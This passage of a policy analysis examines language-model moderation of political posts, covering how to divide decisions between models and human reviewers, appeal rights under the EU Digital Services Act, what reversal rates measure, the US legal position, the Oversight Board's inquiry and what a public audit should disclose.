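The last part adjusts for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose human reviewers find violations in 0.9% of a sample of 10,000 posts. The model flags 5.6% of the sample but 5.85% of all posts, so the sample probably contains slightly too few violations. The weight λ depends on how closely the model's labels follow the human ones, and here the best value is about 0.15. The estimate is 0.9% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 5.6%), or about 0.94%.

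This method can't make a poor model informative. In the main example, it would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 13%. If the model had 99.9% specificity, the reduction would be about 81%. When the model's labels are worthless, λ falls to around zero and the estimate is the human count.

### Who should decide what?

The examples that Meta gives of decisions it will leave to people, appeals of disabled accounts and reports to the police, don't cover elections, candidates or crises. A fuller division of work should depend on whether reliable evidence exists, how much harm a mistake does and how easily the platform can undo it:

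| Situation | What the model can do alone | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| A post closely repeats a claim that fact-checkers have rated | Copy the existing notice | Check each large group of similar posts, and random samples |
| A post gives a wrong voting date or place | Add a link to the official list | Approve removal, once for each group of copies |
| A post may mislead by leaving something out | Find relevant documents | Decide whether to add a notice, and write it |
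| A candidate or party may have broken a rule | Alert reviewers | Have two people agree before any restriction |
| An established account faces a ban | Collect the evidence | Decide before the ban takes effect |
| News is breaking and records are missing | Group copies and look for earlier versions of pictures | Decide whether anything needs urgent action |
| An author appeals | Assemble the post, the rule and the author's reply | Make a fresh decision |
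| The policy needs a change | Test drafts on old posts | Write and approve the new wording |

**Election periods** need extra reviewers. With 99.9% specificity, a rise in the base rate from 0.1% to 1% would increase daily flags from about 190,000 to 999,000, and checking them all would take 2,000 people instead of 380. The platform has to train those people months earlier, because learning local politics takes more than a week. It can rank posts by how many people are likely to see them before the polls close, and let the model add links to the official list on posts awaiting review. It should also avoid changing the model or the prompt just before the vote, because the latest audit would no longer describe the system in use.

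Restricting **candidates'** accounts justifies a slower process because a wrongful restriction can affect the election and there are few enough cases for people to handle. Even if a model proposed 1,000 restrictions a day, two half-hour reviews of each would occupy 125 people. The two reviewers should work separately, and at least one should know the country's politics. The exception is a hijacked account that starts to post scams, where the model could pause new posts for a few minutes until a person reviews the account.

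This gives politicians a protection that their supporters lack, which many people would reasonably resent. The unfairness is smaller if reviewers also check large groups of similar posts before the platform acts on them, because a slogan that 20,000 residents share then gets a human decision too.

**Account bans** should wait for human review because an appeal can't restore the days someone misses during a campaign. Accounts that a spammer has just opened in bulk don't need this review, since they have no history or contacts to lose. For an established account, the reviewer should read the posts behind the proposed ban instead of counting the model's flags, which may all repeat one mistake.

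Crises are the hardest case because people may know no more than the model does. In the first hour after an explosion, a reviewer can't establish who caused it by studying a post. But the reviewer can call the emergency services or a local reporter, and can recognise when a post may get someone hurt, such as one that names a suspect and gives a home address. The platform should already have a rule that lets reviewers remove such posts quickly. It should leave most other unconfirmed claims up, perhaps with a notice that the facts aren't yet known. Once officials or reporters publish reliable information, the model can start comparing posts with it, and reviewers can concentrate on the claims it doesn't settle.

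## How can users and outsiders challenge the labels?

Suppose the city with the disputed polling stations is in the European Union, and the mayor really did shut nine of them. A resident posts the fifteen-word claim on the Wednesday before the vote. The platform's model compares the claim with last month's list and labels the post false, and the platform removes it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives EU residents the right to receive an explanation, complain to the platform and seek a review by an outside body. Users in the United States have these options only if the platform chooses to offer them.

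### One removed post under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the text published by the Council of the EU requires the platform to send the resident a "clear and specific statement of reasons" by the date the removal takes effect. The platform has to name the rule, explain why the post breaks it, set out the facts it relied on and list the ways to challenge the decision. It also has to disclose whether software detected the post or helped to decide the case. A message as vague as the one Meta sent about Lula's page would probably fall short. But the platform doesn't have to reveal which model it used, what the prompt contained or what score the post received.

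Article 20 gives the resident at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform can let a model remove the post without human involvement, but qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which can't be made "solely on the basis of automated means". This rule covers complaints about single posts, so it goes further than Meta's promise that people will make the final decision when users appeal disabled accounts.

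The wording still allows very superficial review, because it doesn't expressly require anyone to judge the post before seeing the model's answer. Having an employee approve hundreds of suggested replies a day might count as supervision, but the experiments on automation bias give little reason to expect that employee to catch the old list of polling stations.

If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the resident choose any certified dispute body. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, count eleven, all currently free for users. The platform must deal with the body in good faith but doesn't have to obey its decision. (Small companies' platforms are exempt from both the complaint and the dispute rules.)

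The resident can also go to court at any stage. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that EU case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaching the Act itself. The resident might instead argue that the platform broke its contract, but few people would pay a lawyer to get a fifteen-word post restored.

Most of these remedies come too late for an election. A dispute body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a highly complex case. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the eleven, took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026, so the resident could expect a decision about two months after the vote. Only the internal complaint could bring the post back in time. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner but sets no deadline, so a platform would have to choose to handle election posts first.

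### Which actions count?

The right to a statement of reasons depends on what the platform did to the post:

| Action | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|
| Remove the post | Yes |
| Suspend the account | Yes |
| Rank the post lower | Yes, if the reason is that it breaks the law or the platform's terms |
| Hide the post behind a warning screen | Probably, because readers can no longer see it directly |
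| Add a reader notice and change nothing else | Unclear |

Article 17 covers "restrictions of the visibility" of a post, but a notice underneath a post doesn't obviously restrict who can see it. A platform could therefore label a true post as false and argue that it doesn't have to give the author an explanation. That is odd, given how much a wrong verdict can lower people's belief in a true headline.

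Platforms often do more than add a notice. In countries with fact-checkers, Meta may also rank a post lower after a "false" rating, and the author could challenge the lower ranking even if they couldn't challenge the notice alone. Meta might answer that a debunked post breaks no rule and so falls outside Article 17. That answer is harder to defend because Article 14 requires platforms to describe in their terms any restrictions they impose on users' content.

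Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists warning screens and lower ranking as examples of the restrictions the Centre has accepted disputes about since March 2026. It doesn't mention plain notices. A platform could settle whether users can challenge them by giving reasons and a way to complain with every notice that calls a post false or misleading.

### What the reversal figures measure

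Users have challenged a huge number of decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), they appealed 165 million through platforms' own systems in two years, and platforms reversed 30%. The rate was 35% for TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024, as the Commission told PPC Land in *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*. Dispute bodies handle far fewer cases but disagree with platforms more often:

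| Reviewer | Period | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own complaint systems | Two years to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Dispute bodies, on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | First half of 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | April 2025 to March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including default decisions | April 2025 to March 2026 | 10,285 | 88% |

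None of these percentages is the moderation system's error rate. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and 100,000 of the removals are mistakes, an error rate of 10%. Complaints come from 6% of the people whose posts were removed by mistake and 1% of those whose posts broke the rules. The platform therefore receives 6,000 justified complaints and 9,000 unjustified ones. If it decides all of them correctly, it reverses 40% of the removals people complained about.

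The reversal rate would match the error rate only if both groups complained equally often and the reviewers made no mistakes. The reversal rate can also be too low, because if the reviewers always accepted the model's label, the platform would reverse nothing and its error rate would still be 10%.

The 88% figure is an even worse measure of the error rate. Appeals Centre Europe can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days, and it did so in 72% of its decisions. A default decision shows that the platform didn't take part properly, but it doesn't show that the platform was wrong to act against the user. Most default decisions concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta sent the content for fewer than 100 of them.

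The Centre's results on misinformation are quite different from its 59% average. It reviewed 12 cases in which a platform had removed a post as misinformation and agreed with the platform every time. It also reviewed 310 posts that had been reported as misinformation but left up, and disagreed with the platform on 31% of them. The 59% is weak evidence about political labels because about half of all the cases the Centre reviewed concerned hate speech. The 12 removals are also weak evidence, because a run of 12 correct ones would not be very surprising even if one such removal in five were wrong.

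Platforms may also fail to carry out a decision in the user's favour. In March 2026 a media charity disputed a TikTok video that used AI to make a newsreader appear to say false things about Russian missiles. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the share of such decisions they implement, so in principle outsiders can check how often they comply.

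Sullivan and colleagues worry instead that the fees reward quantity over quality. Platforms pay whether they win or lose, so a body can earn more by taking more cases. The Act limits this risk by capping fees at the body's costs and forbidding the body to link its members' pay to outcomes. Charging users would lead to fewer weak disputes but also deter the resident who lost one post.

The number of disputes is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe received about 24,000 in the year to March 2026 and 43,000 in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). In November the Commission published an outside *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which found that the system works but is still developing. The problems it lists include fees, disagreement over which decisions are eligible,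 and whether platforms carry out the rulings.

### What platforms must publish

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly reports on moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated systems. Article 42 requires the largest platforms, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population use each month, to report twice a year and break accuracy down by official EU language.

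Until recently, each company chose the format of its own transparency reports. The first reports using a common template were due at the end of February (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). The template includes figures by type of content, country and month, and the share of decisions that software made wholly or partly (Creatives Unite, *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*).

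An "indicator of accuracy" can still mean very different things. The platform in the example above reversed 6,000 of its million removals. If it counted only those as mistakes, it would report an error rate of 0.6%, even though the real rate was 10% and the reversal rate was 40%. A reader can't interpret the number without knowing who checked the decisions and how they chose which ones to check. The Act also doesn't require separate accuracy figures for each political side.

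Researchers can get several other kinds of data:

- **Statements of reasons.** Platforms send these to a public database that the Commission runs. Researchers can count removals by rule and see whether software was involved, but the database doesn't contain the posts, so they can't tell which labels were wrong.
- **Risk assessments and outside audits.** The largest platforms publish these every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as legalistic, lengthy and hard to understand, and their outlet has built a searchable library of them.
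- **Internal data.** Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, which include harm to elections and public debate. This is the most promising route to a sample of labelled political posts, although a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets.
- **Reports under the EU's disinformation code.** Companies that have signed it describe what they say they are doing to limit disinformation. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* covers the first round since the code gained formal status under the Act.

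Much of this is the companies' own account of their work. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD ask platforms to publish measurable indicators so that others can verify whether the platforms' precautions against election risks work.

The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It first found a platform in breach of the Act in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It has also issued preliminary findings on how platforms handle reports and appeals (the law firm RPC, 2026, *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA*). A review of the first half of 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, focuses on children's safety and addictive design (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first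 half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). These cases could make complaints easier and data more available, but none tests whether a platform labels political posts correctly.

### The position in the United States

An American resident who lost the same post would have no general federal right to an explanation, a human review or an outside decision. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) protects platforms from most lawsuits over material they remove in good faith, and the Constitution protects many of their moderation choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and required them to explain removals. The majority reasoned that a platform makes expressive choices when it selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that a government can't override those choices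 to create a better political balance. The Court returned both cases to lower courts without a final ruling on the laws.

Language models may complicate this protection. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person is still making an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model determines what counts as hateful. A company that writes a detailed policy and checks how the model applies it has a better claim to be making the choice than one that only tells the model to look for "disinformation".

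American officials have attacked this kind of moderation as censorship. In a January 2025 executive order, President Trump accused the previous government of pressing platforms to suppress speech in the name of fighting misinformation. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission invited the public to report "tech censorship" by platforms. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* describes "countless attacks from the US" on the Digital Services Act. The European Commission replies that the Act "is not a censorship tool" and cites the 50 million reversals.

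The reversals are weaker evidence than the Commission suggests. They show that people got posts and accounts back, but some platforms offered appeals before the Act. Nobody knows how many of the 50 million decisions platforms would have reversed without it. The Commission also notes that in the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions enforced platforms' own terms rather than the law. Critics can answer that the Act encourages stricter terms, because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to "civic discourse and electoral processes".

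That criticism applies only to the duty to reduce risks, which could lead a nervous company to remove too much. The rights to be given a reason, to complain and to get an outside review help people whose posts a platform has wrongly removed, so a legislator who distrusts platforms' political judgement could reject the duty and still want those rights.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

The Oversight Board can help users outside Europe, but only on Meta's platforms. Its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations, according to the Board's July 2026 report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*. The report tested how leading models respond to users' prompts, not how they judge posts.

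On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board opened an inquiry into moderation by language models. It listed possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations, wider coverage, less distress for reviewers and better moderation in languages with little training data. It also raised concerns about bias, invented facts, trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and whether the systems will protect human rights in a crisis. The Board asked the public how platforms should send cases to human reviewers, handle appeals, and test and audit the models.

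The Board is also drawing on "early, confidential access" to Meta's new system. This could make its report much better informed than anything outsiders can write, but readers may not be able to check the evidence. In March its co-chairs (Aswad and colleagues) responded to Meta's plans by urging the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. The Board doesn't appear to have published a report from the inquiry by early December.

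Meta has committed at least $35 million a year to the Board through 2027, according to InnovationAus. The Board will therefore be judging Meta's most important moderation project shortly before its own funding comes up for renewal. It has still been willing to embarrass the company. In September it called Meta's rules on AI deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*), and it criticised the No Kings and Brazilian restrictions while the inquiry was under way.

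The Oversight Board's lack of power is a bigger problem than its funding. Meta didn't consult the Board before ending fact-checking in the US, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. Meta says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That total can include recommendations that Meta studies but never adopts. The Board wants its new guidance to apply to every company, but no other company had publicly shown interest in working with it by July, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

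Meta's money also helped to start Appeals Centre Europe, through a grant from the trust that administers the Board, as the Stanford Center for Internet and Society notes in *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. The Centre's decisions do not obviously favour Meta. It overturned 55% of the Facebook removals it reviewed, 47% of those on Instagram and 49% of those on TikTok.

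### What a public audit should disclose

Complaints and dispute bodies deal with one decision at a time, but many faults appear only across thousands of posts. An audit that let outsiders find them would need to publish at least the following for each rule that affects political speech:

| What to publish | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| The full policy text, with the date of every change | Whether the labels follow the rule, and whether someone changed the rule before an election |
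| The model version, prompt version and thresholds, with dates | Whether a jump in removals followed a change to the system |
| Posts, flags and the share of sampled flags that were wrong, by language | Whether the system works in languages with few speakers |
| The same figures by political side, with swap-test results | Whether one side's acceptable posts face a higher risk |
| An estimate of missed violations, with its margin of error | Whether few flags mean few violations |
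| Complaints, reversals, default decisions and time taken | Whether people can get mistakes corrected before they stop mattering |

The audit should report notices, lower ranking, removals and bans separately. A breakdown by audience size would also be useful, because CyberWell (2026), in its comment to the Board's inquiry, complains of inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings.

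Outsiders can estimate the risk that an acceptable post will be flagged if they know how many posts each side wrote, how many were flagged and what share of those flags were wrong. Suppose each side writes about a million posts. The platform flags 5,000 from the challenger's supporters, 30% of them wrongly, and 3,000 from the mayor's supporters, 40% of them wrongly. That makes about 1,500 acceptable posts flagged on the challenger's side and 1,200 on the mayor's, so the challenger's side faces the higher risk even though a smaller share of the flags on its posts are wrong.

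Sorting people by politics creates a privacy problem, because a list of users' inferred party loyalties would be dangerous if it leaked. The auditor could instead use posts from candidates and party organisations, or ask a mixed panel which side a post favours without showing who wrote it.

The platform should test the system each quarter on a fixed set of old posts and a fresh random sample to track changes over time. If precision stays at 90% on the old posts but falls to 75% on the new ones, the posts have probably changed, perhaps because of a new slogan. If both fall just after a system update, the update is the likelier cause. The auditor should keep the old posts secret so that engineers can't tune the model to them.

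Companies can reasonably object to publishing a prompt that lists scammers' coded phrases, because that would help people evade it, but voters are entitled to read a rule on false polling addresses. Where secrecy is justified, the platform could give the prompt to the auditor and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Outsiders would then know if the prompt had changed, and an investigator could later confirm which version was in use on election day.

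The auditor should choose which posts and dates to check. If the platform chose them, it could report excellent results from a quiet month and leave out the week before a vote.
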